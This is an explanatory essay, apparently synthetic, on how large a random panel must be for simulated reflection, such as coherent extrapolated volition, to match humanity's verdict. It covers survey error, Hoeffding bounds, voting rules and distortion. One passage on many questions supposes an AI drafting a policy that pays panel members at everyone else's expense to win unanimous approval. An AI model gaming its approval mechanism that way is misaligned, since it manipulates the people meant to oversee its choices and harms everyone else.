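# Sample size and sampling error when reflection runs on a random subset of humanity

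## What it means to run reflection on a sample of humanity

Some proposals base an advanced AI system's goals on idealized reflection, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought for longer and heard one another's arguments. Suppose an AI is to act on what the eight billion people now alive would conclude from such reflection, but has only enough computing power to simulate a thousand of them. It could choose a thousand people at random, run the reflection on them and act on the result, which may differ from what all eight billion would have concluded. The size of the difference depends on which people happen to be chosen, the rule for combining their views into one decision, how far reflection brings people's values together, and how people influence one another during the reflection.

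A reflection procedure is a specified process, simulated or real, that takes people as they are and returns what they would conclude after idealized thought and discussion. Its output, the verdict, may be a choice, a ranking or a degree of support. The target verdict is what the same procedure would return if all of humanity took part. A panel is a randomly selected group that stands in for humanity, and each random selection is a draw. Sampling error is the part of the difference between a panel's verdict and the target verdict that comes from who happened to be drawn.

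### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known goal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal that a small research group, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, should give to a superintelligent AI. In the essay's example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, but his volition is box B, because the diamond is in box B and he would ask for that box if he knew. Extrapolating a volition means working this out for much harder questions, starting from a model of the person's mind and adding knowledge, time to think, and the changes of character the person wants. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the extrapolated Fred rejects the killing.

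The essay uses three terms to describe how extrapolated wishes can be indefinite. Spread is unpredictability. For example, Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events nobody can foresee. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he did not get it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is today. Fred would readily agree with a short-distance wish once he heard the explanation, but he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

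The AI is to act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and there is no strong opposition. Preventing something takes less agreement than steering the world towards one particular outcome. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity may lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. A panel therefore has to reproduce the strength and clarity of humanity's views as well as their numbers, which is more than an opinion poll has to do. Yudkowsky treats these rules as provisional, so anyone estimating sampling error has to state which rule they assume.

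CEV is also only an initial dynamic, a first process whose output may include the design of its own replacement. A panel could correct an error caused by its small size by concluding that the AI should consult everyone in the next round, or it could design a successor that makes the error permanent.

### The case for a sample and the case for a census

The reason for sampling is to reduce the work. If each person reflects alone, simulating a thousand people instead of eight billion divides the work by eight million. If every pair of people must also hear each other out, the number of conversations falls from about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ to 499,500. People's brains must also be recorded before any simulation starts, and *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a 2011 post on LessWrong, doubts that anyone could afford to record seven billion brains in detail or could deal with the people who refused.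 The post prefers a hand-picked group such as Nobel laureates, and a commenter mentions a random sample as one alternative. The two are statistically very different because laureates share traits that set them apart from everyone else, and adding more laureates would not remove that difference.

Yudkowsky did not expect the extrapolation to need every detail of every person. He suggested that an approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree with some proposition, and that this might be enough to act on. His uncertainty comes from imperfect modelling, but a random sample of about 2,650 people would give a 99% interval of the same width for a simple vote, provided that each person's reflected views do not depend on who else takes part.

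He includes everyone mainly to be fair and to avoid conflict, rather than to gain precision. Programmers have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else, and a goal that favoured one group would give everyone else a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions. He tests this on an extreme case, a team of al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely fear making a mistake. They could not expect an American atheist to accept advice to consult only Muslims. The best advice they could give is to consult the whole world, so he follows it himself.

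Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, presents "everyone now alive" as a Schelling point for whom to include, meaning a choice people settle on without discussion because it stands out. This group includes everybody in the current political process. It leaves out the dead because they cannot withdraw their support, and the living can still decide, on reflection, to give weight to what the dead would have wanted. It leaves out other mammals because including them from the start would fix a moral judgement that people might revise, and because nobody knows what an extrapolated animal would want. It includes young children and uncontacted tribes, although they have no power to object, partly because they will live in the future that results. One commenter on the page disagrees, arguing that weighting people by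 current influence, or giving equal weight to everyone who has ever lived, also has defenders, and that equal weight for the living takes so much influence away from researchers, investors and regulators that it may provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent.

These reasons would apply even if the panel's verdict matched humanity's exactly, because 7,999,999,000 people would still have had no part in producing it. Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to know that his own choices had played a role, for the sense of participation, though he guessed that CEV could work without it.

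A lottery keeps some of the advantages of a census. Everyone has the same chance of a place, one in eight million, and nobody knows before the draw who will be chosen. Someone still has to set the boundary of who is eligible, and control of the draw becomes a new source of conflict. If programmers could inspect the verdicts of several panels and keep the one they liked, the lottery would be a sham. Yudkowsky would allow programmers about three attempts at a workable extrapolation, and counts a choice among three as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). By that measure, choosing freely among the verdicts of 1,000 panels would give them about 10 bits.

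Equal chances do not make a lottery safe either. A 2023 addition to the Arbital article credits Thomas Cederborg with an observation about bargaining in which one randomly chosen person decides for everyone if talks fail. This fallback is the same as a panel of one. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for all the others, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The fallback is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, slightly worse than nothing, and the 1% can demand almost the entire future in exchange for giving up the fallback.

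The set of living people is partly a matter of chance. It leaves out someone who died last week and someone who will be born next week, and if small accidents in the past had gone differently, other people would be alive today. People could also manipulate the set, for instance by prolonging the lives of those whose values they like. Counting only those alive at a particular date and time prevents manipulation after that date but doesn't remove the role of chance. A more thorough remedy is to have the living first reflect only on who should count, and then run the main reflection on everyone they decide should count.

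If the proper target is a wider class of possible people, a census of everyone alive is only a large sample. If living people were independent draws from that class, sampling error would typically shift the result of a vote by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. But the living share a history that other possible people do not, so their verdict could differ from the wider class's verdict by much more.

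### Standard error, variance and bias

A simple random sample of size *n* is a panel chosen so that every group of *n* people in the population has the same chance of being selected. If humanity consisted of five people whose support for some option, after reflection, was 10, 30, 40, 70 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, the target verdict would be their average, 50. There are ten possible panels of two, and their average support ranges from 20 (the people at 10 and 30) to 85 (the people at 70 and 100).

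The average of those ten verdicts is exactly 50. Statisticians call such a method unbiased because the errors of single draws, some too high and some too low, average to zero. The variance measures the size of these errors as the average squared distance of the ten verdicts from their mean, which here is 375. Its square root, 19.4 points, is the standard error of a single draw. With a panel of four, the standard error falls to 7.9 points.

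If a fault in the simulation lowers everyone's support by 8 points, the verdicts scatter as widely as before, but around 42, so the method has a bias of −8. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the true target of 50, is the variance plus the square of the bias. That is 375 + 64 = 439 for a panel of two and 62.5 + 64 = 126.5 for a panel of four. When all five take part, the variance is zero and the mean squared error is 64.

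### Three readings of the target verdict

In this example, each person's reflected view was a fixed number that didn't depend on who else was on the panel. That holds if people reflect alone and some rule then combines the results. In that case, sampling error works as it does in an ordinary opinion poll, except that the poll measures what people would think after reflection instead of what they think now.

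Yudkowsky writes that CEV's model of humanity's volition should not extrapolate the person you would become "alone in a padded cell". People shape each other, and he hopes to capture, among other things, the social pressure that makes them kinder. On this reading, the target is what everyone would conclude after reflecting together, and a person's final view depends on who else is present.

The five-person example can show the effect with the simulation fault removed. Suppose the person at 100 is so persuasive that everyone else in the same group ends up 10 points higher after reflection. When all five reflect together, the other four rise by 10 and the average is 58. A panel of two includes the persuasive person in only four of the ten possible draws, so the average verdict over all ten is 52. Even though the draw is fair, panels of two fall 6 points short on average, and panels of four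 fall 2 points short.

When reflection is social, a panel can go wrong in two ways. It may contain the wrong mix of people, and even if it is representative, a discussion among a thousand people may turn out differently from one among eight billion. An argument that occurs to one person in a million would occur to about 8,000 people in the full discussion, but a panel of a thousand has about a 0.1% chance of including anyone who thinks of it. If the argument is good and spreads, nearly every panel will miss something that all of humanity would have learned.

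The 52, which is the average verdict over all possible panels of a given size, can also be the target itself. If humanity split at random into eight million panels of a thousand, each panel reflected separately, and someone averaged the results, the average would be almost exactly the target for panels of that size. Panels have no bias relative to this target by definition, so their only error is the scatter from draw to draw, which has a standard error of 21.4 points for panels of two. An AI can estimate that scatter by drawing several panels and comparing their verdicts.

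But the target changes with the size of the panel, from 52 for two people to 56 for four, which is awkward if it is supposed to express what humanity wants. And when verdicts are choices, they may have no average. If 60% of panels choose one future and 40% another, turning those frequencies into a decision requires another rule.

The full-participation target is therefore 50 if people reflect alone and 58 if they reflect together. The average over panels is an easier-to-measure substitute for that target. Drawing more panels of two would make the estimate converge to 52, but a researcher couldn't tell from those panels that all five people together would have reached 58.

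### Panels in politics and in language models

Governments and researchers already run reflection on samples of real people. In a minipublic, usually between 12 and 200 randomly selected citizens hear from experts, discuss a question in moderated groups and make recommendations. The political scientist James Fishkin holds that such a panel should reach the conclusion the whole public would reach if it deliberated under the same good conditions. This standard is close to the idea of a target verdict. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues describe how the modern revival of deliberative democracy has concentrated on these panels, and ask whether technology can spread some of the benefits to the rest of society.

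Fishkin's standard compares a panel with a public that has also deliberated. Critics object that a panel that has spent days with experts no longer resembles the public it came from, but this is true only of the public's present opinions. Nobody has observed a public that has deliberated. Eight billion people, or even the citizens of one country, cannot hold a single conversation. In practice, the closest they could come is to deliberate in separate small groups. If so, the political standard is the average over panels, and it leaves open what a single discussion among everyone would have produced.

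Minipublics are too expensive for routine use. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, put the price of a reasonably representative one at hundreds of thousands of dollars. AI systems face millions of small questions about values, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion, so Leike proposed simulating the panels with language models. Developers would collect difficult questions and pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on them, with AI assistants to look up facts. Each participant would also write a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views. A language model trained on the recordings would learn to imitate each participant given that description, and copies of the model with different descriptions could then deliberate on new questions. Leike estimated that one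 dollar paid for dozens of hours of simulated discussion at 2023 prices.

The copies' views still have to be combined into one answer. Leike considered discussion until the group finds a compromise, ranked voting, and quadratic voting, which lets people put more of their influence into the questions they care about most. He also proposed checking the draw by rerunning the deliberation with different simulated members and seeing how much the answer changes. Simulation makes these repeated draws practical, and they measure the variation that comes from the choice of backgrounds. But as Leike acknowledged, the few people who recorded the original deliberations shape every panel, so their peculiarities would not show up as disagreement between draws. Whether the copies are accurate is a separate question.

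Leike presented the scheme as a concrete but more modest step towards CEV. CEV would require simulated people whose values develop as they learn, possibly ending up far from where they began. Leike wanted the panels to represent people's present values, and would wait for real people to change their minds before recording new deliberations. This limits moral progress to the pace at which real people change their minds. It also lets developers test the scheme by putting the same question to a real minipublic and comparing its answer with the panel's. Leike considered this comparison the most informative measure of success and the most expensive.

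## How sample size controls the error in a vote or an average

If each person reflects alone and then votes yes or no on an option, and the verdict depends only on the count, we can calculate the panel size needed with formulas from survey statistics. About a thousand people are enough to measure humanity's support to within 3 percentage points. Deciding a close vote, or weighing a rare but intense objection, can take hundreds of thousands.

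### Estimating support

If *p* is the share of humanity that would say yes after reflection, a randomly drawn person says yes with probability *p*. Counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0, that person's answer has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of yeses on a panel of *n* people has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* gives the panel's share of yeses and divides the variance by *n*², leaving *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error of the share is the square root of this variance, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

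Over many draws, the shares found by panels of more than a few dozen people roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. Statisticians write this multiplier as *z*. For 99% it is 2.58. If the panel's share has to fall within a distance *e* of the truth, setting *e* equal to *z* standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*²

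Nobody knows *p* before the draw, so planners set *p*(1 − *p*) to its maximum, 0.25, which occurs when opinion splits evenly. At 95% confidence, a margin of error of 3 points then requires about 1,067 people, and 1 point requires 9,604. Reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many people, so 0.1 point requires 960,400.

In the teaching slides *Predicting the Outcome of an Election*, Fernandez-Granda (2018) imagines a city of 8 million where 54.7% of people support one candidate. A poll of 1,000 finds 545 supporters, an error of only 0.2 points. To see whether this was luck, he repeats the poll 10,000 times, then does the same with polls of 10,000 and 100,000 people. The standard error formula gives 1.6, 0.5 and 0.16 points for the three sizes. The first poll was fairly lucky, since only about one in eight polls of 1,000 comes that close.

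Most real deliberative panels are much smaller. Spada and a co-author write in the post *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar innovations* that these panels usually have about 70 members or fewer, although the political scientist Robert Dahl suggested 1,000 when he proposed them. With 70 members, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 12 points either way. For a population divided by ethnicity, age, income, region and gender, they calculate that a panel would need about 925,000 people to measure opinion in every combination of these groups to within 5 points. A verdict that depends only on the overall count needs far fewer people, because a random panel of 1,067 estimates humanity's overall support to within 3 points even if many of the combinations are missing from it.

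### Why eight billion people need no larger a sample than eight million

The formula for *n* does not include the population size because it treats the draws as independent, as they would be if the same person could be chosen twice. A real panel never includes anyone twice, which makes it slightly more accurate. For a population of *N* people, this multiplies the standard error by the finite-population correction, √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)).

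The correction is large when the panel contains much of the population. In the earlier example of five people, the variance of individual support is 1,000, so the average of two independent draws would have a variance of 500. Multiplying by (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) gives 375, the same figure found by listing all ten panels.

The size of a large population hardly affects how many people a panel needs. Estimating support to within 1 point at 95% confidence takes 9,593 people from a population of eight million and 9,604 from a population of eight billion. The numbers are close because each person drawn has almost exactly the same chance, *p*, of saying yes, whoever was drawn before. The difference becomes noticeable only when the panel is a sizeable fraction of the smaller population. Estimating support to within 0.1 point, for example, takes about 857,000 people from eight million and 960,000 from eight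 billion.

### From measuring support to getting the verdict right

An AI that follows the majority only needs the panel's majority to be on the same side as humanity's, even if the exact levels of support differ. How difficult this is depends on the margin, δ, which is the distance between humanity's true support and the threshold. If 60% of humanity would say yes and the threshold is 50%, the margin is 10 points. News reports usually use "margin" to mean the gap between two candidates, which here is 20 points.

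By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the panel's majority is wrong is at most exp(−2*n*δ²), where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and *e* here is the constant equal to about 2.718.

To prove this, let *S* be the expected number of yeses, *np*, minus the number in the panel. The panel can be wrong only if *S* is at least *n*δ. For any positive *s*, exp(*sS*) is never negative, and it is at least exp(*sn*δ) whenever the panel is wrong. So the chance of a wrong panel is at most the average of exp(*sS*) divided by exp(*sn*δ). When every score lies between 0 and 1, each member contributes a factor of at most exp(*s*²/8) to that average, which makes the bound exp(*ns*²/8 − *sn*δ). This bound is smallest at *s* = 4δ, where it equals exp(−2*n*δ²).

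Multiplying the members' factors together assumes independent draws, but real panels choose nobody twice. Hoeffding also proved that choosing nobody twice can never make the average of exp(*sS*) larger, so the bound still holds (Bardenet and Maillard, 2013, *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*). The bound needs no normal approximation and is valid for panels of any size, but members must reflect alone, since people who influence one another provide less independent evidence.

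For a risk of 1%, the bound requires *n* to be at least ln(100)/(2δ²), or about 2.3/δ². This means roughly 230 people at a margin of 10 points, 23,000 at 1 point and 2.3 million at 0.1 point. These sizes are conservative, and the normal approximation requires about 40% fewer people. It uses a multiplier of 2.33 for 99% because only errors in one direction can reverse the verdict. In the city where 54.7% support one candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the risk that a poll of 1,000 shows the wrong majority to 1.2%, while the normal approximation gives about 0.14%.

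The same method works for other thresholds. If the AI may act only when at least 90% of humanity would agree, the margin is the distance between true support and 90%, and Hoeffding's sample size for a given margin stays the same. But answers vary less when most people agree. Their variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is only 0.098 at 89% support. If true support is 89%, the normal approximation requires about 5,300 people to keep the risk of a false pass at 1%, compared with 13,500 for a 1-point margin around 50%. Bardenet and Maillard also give Bernstein's inequality, which provides a guarantee and uses the variance of the answers as well as their range. It requires about 9,300 people here, compared with Hoeffding's 23,000.

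| Distance in points | Estimate support to within this distance (95%) | Right side of any threshold (99%, Hoeffding) | Right side of 50% (99%, normal approximation) | Right side of 90% when support is lower (99%, normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 230 | 130 | 87 |
| 3 | 1,067 | 2,560 | 1,500 | 680 |
| 1 | 9,604 | 23,000 | 13,500 | 5,300 |
| 0.1 | 960,400 | 2.3 million | 1.35 million | 491,000 |

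The required sample size grows with 1/δ² no matter how the answers are analyzed. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, point out that predicting a two-way vote is at least as hard as telling a coin that lands heads slightly more than half the time from one that lands heads slightly less than half the time. Every method for telling the coins apart needs a number of tosses proportional to 1/δ² times the logarithm of one over the permitted risk, so a better method can reduce only the constant factor.

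### When nobody knows the margin

A designer who has to choose the panel's size in advance does not know which row of the table applies, because the margin depends on the opinions the panel is meant to discover. If the true margin is zero, about half of all panels will favor each side, however large they are.

For extremely small margins, the panel approaches a census. A margin of 0.001 points among eight billion people is 80,000 people, and Hoeffding's formula would require a sample of 23 billion. Serfling (1974) tightened the bound by accounting for the fraction of the population already drawn, which reduces the required sample to about 5.9 billion people, nearly three-quarters of humanity. A wrong verdict in such a close vote may do little harm if people on both sides care equally strongly.

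Another approach is to keep drawing people until the answer is clear. Recalculating an ordinary 99% interval after every new person and stopping as soon as it excludes 50% is unsafe, because each look adds another chance of error. *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections* (De, Kar and Sanyal, 2026) outlines a safer method. It estimates support for each option to within a wide margin of error, then repeatedly halves that margin until it is small compared with the gap between the two leading options. Each halving takes about four times as many people, so the last round needs most of the people drawn. The permitted risk of error has to cover all the rounds together, which adds only a logarithmic factor to the total number of people.

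In a risk-limiting audit, election auditors also draw paper ballots at random until the sample confirms the reported winner. The risk limit caps the chance of confirming a wrong winner. With a 5% limit, *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) gives an average of about 600 ballots when the gap between two candidates is 10 points, and 2,400 when it is 5. *ClipAudit* (2017) cites the formula 2 ln(1/α)/*m*² for this kind of audit, where α is the risk limit and *m* is the gap. Because *m* is twice the margin δ, this equals ln(1/α)/(2δ²), the size that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a fixed panel. The audit's figure is an average, however, and *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* suggests an initial sample two to four times as large for a 90% chance of finishing without drawing more.

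This audit method, called BRAVO, relies on the reported vote shares. *ClipAudit* gives an example with 50,000 ballots in which the true result is 60–40 but officials report 70–30. The reported winner is correct, but BRAVO would probably examine every ballot. The rule proposed in *ClipAudit* does not use the reported shares, and it needed an average of 143 ballots in experiments on a 60–40 race. A panel on reflected values has no official result to check, so it also needs a rule that works without reported shares. Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, developed one for finding the most common of several answers. They proved that its sample size becomes optimal as the permitted risk approaches zero, and used it to forecast elections.

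### Many questions at once

An AI would need guidance on many questions. The same panel can answer all of them, but the panel may be unrepresentative on any one of them. By the union bound, the probability that at least one answer is badly wrong is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate questions, even if the answers are strongly related.

For one question, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error larger than *e* in either direction to 2 exp(−2*ne*²). For *k* questions the total is at most 2*k* exp(−2*ne*²). Keeping this below 1% requires

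*n* ≥ ln(200*k*)/(2*e*²)

Keeping the error within 3 points requires a panel of about 2,900 people for one question and 10,600 for a million questions. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions adds only about 1,280 people, because the chance of a large error falls exponentially as the panel grows.

Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, obtain the same logarithmic growth for a stricter standard. The panel must reproduce the whole distribution of each measured feature, not just its average. For example, it must reflect how many people hold a view weakly, moderately or strongly. The required panel size does not depend on the size of the population.

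These guarantees apply only to a list of questions fixed before anyone sees the panel's answers. If each of a million policies is supported by a different random half of humanity, a panel of 20 will unanimously support about one of them on average, because the chance that all 20 members support a given policy is about one in a million. A panel of 10,600 prevents this for a list of a million, and the AI may then safely pick the policy with the most support. But if the AI can write new policies after studying the panel, it could go beyond the list and propose a large payment to every panel member at everyone else's expense, which the panel might approve unanimously.

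*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) considers packages that give a yes or no answer on every issue, and a rule that picks the package agreeing best with a sample of people's opinions. Because the package is chosen to fit the sample, agreement in the sample overstates agreement in the population, a problem known in machine learning as overfitting. An error bound for one package chosen in advance therefore does not apply. In the paper's analysis, which uses machine learning theory, the required sample grows with the VC dimension of the set of permitted packages, which is the largest number of issues on which the packages can produce every possible combination of answers. The VC dimension is a million if packages may answer each of a million issues independently, but 1 if the issues line up on a single scale and each package is a cutoff on that scale.

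With a large enough sample, every permitted package has nearly the same agreement in the sample as in the population. If the two differ by at most 2 points for every package, the package with the most agreement in the sample has at most 4 points less agreement in the population than the truly best one, because the sample may overstate agreement with the first by 2 points and understate agreement with the second by 2. Qiu's formula shows how the required sample grows but not how many people it must include, because the formula contains an unspecified constant. In practice, one panel could instead propose the policy and a freshly drawn panel could vote on it. The second panel would vote on a single fixed question, for which 2,900 people are enough.

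### Choosing among several options

When there are more than two options, the required sample size also depends on the voting rule. Bhattacharyya and Dey define the margin of an election as the smallest fraction of votes that would have to change to produce a different winner. For two options, this is the same as δ. They ask how many votes must be sampled to predict the winner with a given risk of error.

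Under plurality voting, where each person names one option and the most popular wins, the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of voters or the number of options. The shares must add up to 100%, so few options can have large shares, and small shares have small sampling errors. Under approval voting, where people may support any number of options, and Borda voting, which awards points by position in each person's ranking, many options can have similar high scores. The required sample size then grows with the logarithm of the number of options, for the same reason as with many questions.

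Bhattacharyya and Dey could prove only a much weaker guarantee for the single transferable vote, which eliminates the least popular option in each round and passes its votes to those voters' next choices. The sample it requires grows roughly with the cube of the number of options. An early elimination can change all the later rounds. Iceland, Kahng and Saber (2024), in *Sampling Winners in Ranked Choice Voting*, give an example with eight voters and four options, A to D. Each option is the first choice of two voters, and everyone who does not put D first puts it second. Ties are broken alphabetically, so D is eliminated first, its votes pass to A, and A eventually wins. If the sample leaves out one voter whose favourite is A, B or C, that favourite is eliminated first and D wins; if it leaves out one of D's voters, B wins. Every sample of seven votes therefore gives the wrong winner, and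 the same happens in larger elections with the same proportions when the sample leaves out a single vote.

Such cases require a near-tie. Iceland and colleagues tested 275 real elections and found that applying a voting rule to a sample of the votes was, on average, among the best ways to predict that rule's result on all the votes, and that accuracy rose with sample size. In *Can We Predict the Election Outcome from Sampled Votes?*, Micha and Shah (2020) found a similar contrast when they simulated 1,000 voters ranking five options. When the voters' rankings clustered around a common order, a sample of 3% of the votes predicted the complete group ranking at least 98% of the time under every voting rule they tested, but when every ranking was equally likely, a sample of that size succeeded less than 4% of the time. Predicting a complete ranking is harder than predicting a winner, since putting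 one pair of options in the wrong order counts as a failure. But the results show that the sample size needed depends strongly on how similar people's views are.

Some verdicts might have two levels, for instance if each country reached its own conclusion and the majority of countries decided for humanity. The obvious method is to sample countries and then sample enough people in each to predict its result, but the total sample is then the product of two large numbers. Earlier methods for two-candidate elections of this kind needed a number of votes that grew as 1/δ⁴, where δ is the margin, when districts had similar populations and as 1/δ⁶ when they did not. De and colleagues reduced this to about 1/δ², ignoring logarithmic factors, for districts of any size and any number of candidates. At a margin of 1 point, 1/δ² is 10,000 and 1/δ⁴ is 100 million. Their method works without the margin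 being known beforehand, so the two-level rule needs a sample only a little larger than a direct vote with the same margin.

### Weighing strong preferences

In Yudkowsky's example, a weak preference held by 60% of people loses to a strong preference held by 10%, but he gives no numbers for the strength of either. Suppose that the 60% score an option at +1, the 10% score it at −7 and the other 30% score it at 0. The average is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the correct verdict is no.

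The size formula still works if the variance of these scores replaces *p*(1 − *p*). The average squared score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 49 = 5.5, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 5.49. To get the sign of the average right in 99% of draws, the panel needs 2.33² × 5.49/0.1², or about 3,000 people.

If the opponents are instead only 0.1% of humanity but oppose the option at −700, the average is still −0.1, but the variance is about 491 and the required panel is about 265,000. A panel of 1,000 has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of containing no opponents. The average score on such a panel is about +0.6 with an apparent standard error of 0.015, which looks like overwhelming evidence for the option, and nothing in these figures shows that opponents are missing.

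Making the panel ten times as large helps little. A panel of 10,000 contains ten of these opponents on average and needs at least nine to reach the right verdict, so it is still wrong about a third of the time. Even a panel of 100,000 is wrong about 7% of the time. A panel of 4,600 has a 99% chance of including at least one opponent, but to reach the right verdict it must include them in nearly the right proportion.

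The sample size that Hoeffding's inequality requires depends heavily on the most extreme possible score. It is about 15,000 people when scores run from −7 to +1, and about 113 million when they run from −700 to +1. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, reduces these figures to about 5,300 and 473,000. If scores have no limit, no fixed panel size is safe, because an even smaller group with an even stronger objection could always reverse the verdict.

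Capping the scores makes a small panel reliable but may change the verdict it is meant to estimate. With a cap of −7, the 0.1% of opponents subtract only 0.007 from the average, and humanity's verdict changes from no to yes. This matters particularly for Yudkowsky's proposal because he wanted it to be easier to block an action than to authorize one. The panel has to be larger if a small minority can raise stronger objections.

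## Bounds on the loss from letting a panel decide

A panel can reach the wrong verdict without doing much harm. If 50.1% of humanity would prefer one option after reflection and 49.9% the other, a panel of 100,000 picks the less popular option about a quarter of the time, but almost as many people gain from the mistake as lose by it. A designer may therefore care more about how much worse the panel's verdict is for the population than about whether it matches humanity's. Limiting this loss often takes a much smaller panel than making a match likely, and the limit holds even when nobody knows the margin.

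### The worst expected loss in a two-option vote

Suppose everyone has the same stake in the decision, so that getting their preferred option instead of the other is worth 1 to each person. If a share ½ + δ of humanity prefers option A, choosing B instead of A takes 1 from each of these people and gives 1 to everyone else. The average net loss per person is (½ + δ) − (½ − δ) = 2δ.

When opinion is fairly evenly split, the standard error of the panel's share is about 1/(2√*n*), so true support lies *x* = 2δ√*n* standard errors above the threshold. The chance that most of the panel prefers B is then about Φ(−*x*), the share of a normal distribution that lies more than *x* standard errors below its mean. The expected loss is this chance multiplied by the cost of a mistake:

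2δ × Φ(−*x*) = *x*Φ(−*x*)/√*n*

At *x* = 0 the loss is zero, because the two options are equally good for the population. When *x* is large, a mistake would mean a large loss, but it is so rare that the expected loss is again close to zero. In between, *x*Φ(−*x*) reaches a maximum of about 0.17 at *x* = 0.75, so the expected loss is never more than about 0.17/√*n* of one person's stake.

For a panel of 100, the worst case is a population in which 53.8% prefer the better option. The panel is wrong 23% of the time and each mistake loses 7.5% of a stake, so the expected loss is 1.7% of a stake. The worst-case expected loss falls to 0.54% for a panel of 1,000 and 0.17% for a panel of 10,000. A panel needs about 13,500 people to be 99% sure of reaching the right verdict at a margin of 1 point.

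Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Representative Committees of Peers*, proved a similar result about the number of people who don't get what they want. They bounded the ratio of the expected number when a random panel decides by majority to the lowest possible number. For a panel of one the ratio can be almost 2, and for a panel of three it is at most about 1.32. For a panel of *n* it is at most 1 + 3.64/√*n*, and for some populations it is at least about 1 + 0.32/√*n* when *n* is large. The calculation above gives about 1 + 0.34/√*n*, since near a tie about half the population loses either way, and 0.17 is 34% of one half. In their proof, the worst case is also near a tie, at a margin proportional to 1/√*n*.

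This ratio does not depend on the number of questions. Expected losses add up, so the average expected loss over a million decisions by the same panel is no greater than the largest expected loss on any single decision. In the earlier calculations, the required panel size grew with the number of questions because the panel had to be right on all of them at once, which is not required here.

The loss formula can also help decide when to stop adding people. If consulting each person costs *c*, measured in units of one person's stake, then for a population of *N* the loss plus the cost of consulting *n* people is, at worst, 0.17*N*/√*n* + *cn*. This is smallest when *n* = (0.085*N*/*c*)^(2/3). For eight billion people, the best panel size is about 770,000 if *c* is 1 and 7,700 if *c* is 1,000. Meir and colleagues derive the same two-thirds power without the constant.

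Another option is to weight each panel member by the share of the population whose views are closest to that member's. On a single yes-or-no question this nearly eliminates mistakes, because the panel is wrong only if it contains nobody from the majority. But finding the weights means asking everyone which side they are on, which amounts to holding the full vote. Over many questions the weights can do harm, because people who disagree with one another in different ways may all be closest to the same small bloc. If most people are in that position, the bloc's members decide everything. In the worst case the total cost stays at least 12.5% above the minimum, however large the panel is. Among rules that use only how often each pair of people agrees, an unweighted random panel with majority voting has the best worst case.

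When stakes differ, the worst expected loss is roughly 0.17σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of individuals' gains and losses, if the panel is large enough for the normal approximation to hold. In the earlier example, where 0.1% of people score an option at −700 and the average score is −0.1, a panel of 1,000 wrongly approves the option 37% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.037 per person. That figure is small because it is averaged over everyone, but each time the option is approved, eight million people suffer a loss 700 times as large as a supporter's gain.

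### Distortion when there are many options

To compare more than two options, researchers need a way to describe how much worse one is than another for each person. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) represents people and options as points in a space, where the distance between a person and an option measures how bad the option is for that person. Distances must be the same in both directions and obey the triangle inequality, which means going directly from one point to another is never longer than going by way of a third. An option's social cost is its total distance from everyone. The panel picks the option with the smallest total distance from its own members.

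The distortion of the panel's choice is the social cost of that choice divided by the social cost of the population's best option. For a random panel, the numerator is the expected social cost of its choice. A bound on distortion has to hold for every possible arrangement of people and options.

One of their examples has ten people and three options, with social costs of 101, 39 and 49. The second option is best for the population. Of the 45 possible panels of two, 17 choose the first option, 18 the second and 10 the third, so the expected social cost is (17 × 101 + 18 × 39 + 10 × 49)/45, or about 64.6. Dividing by 39 gives a distortion of about 1.66. The distortion is 2.59 if the panel chooses the first option and 1 if it chooses the second.

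For any selection method that gives everyone the same chance of a place, the expected distortion is at most 3 − 2*n*/*N*. To see why, let O be the population's best option and W the panel's choice. The members' total distance to W is no greater than their total distance to O, or they would have chosen O. For a person outside the panel, the distance to W is at most the distance to O plus the distance from O to W. The distance from O to W is no longer than the route through any panel member, so averaging over the members shows that it is at most their mean distance to O plus their mean distance to W. Since their mean distance to W is no greater than their mean distance to O, the distance from O to W is at most twice their mean distance to O.

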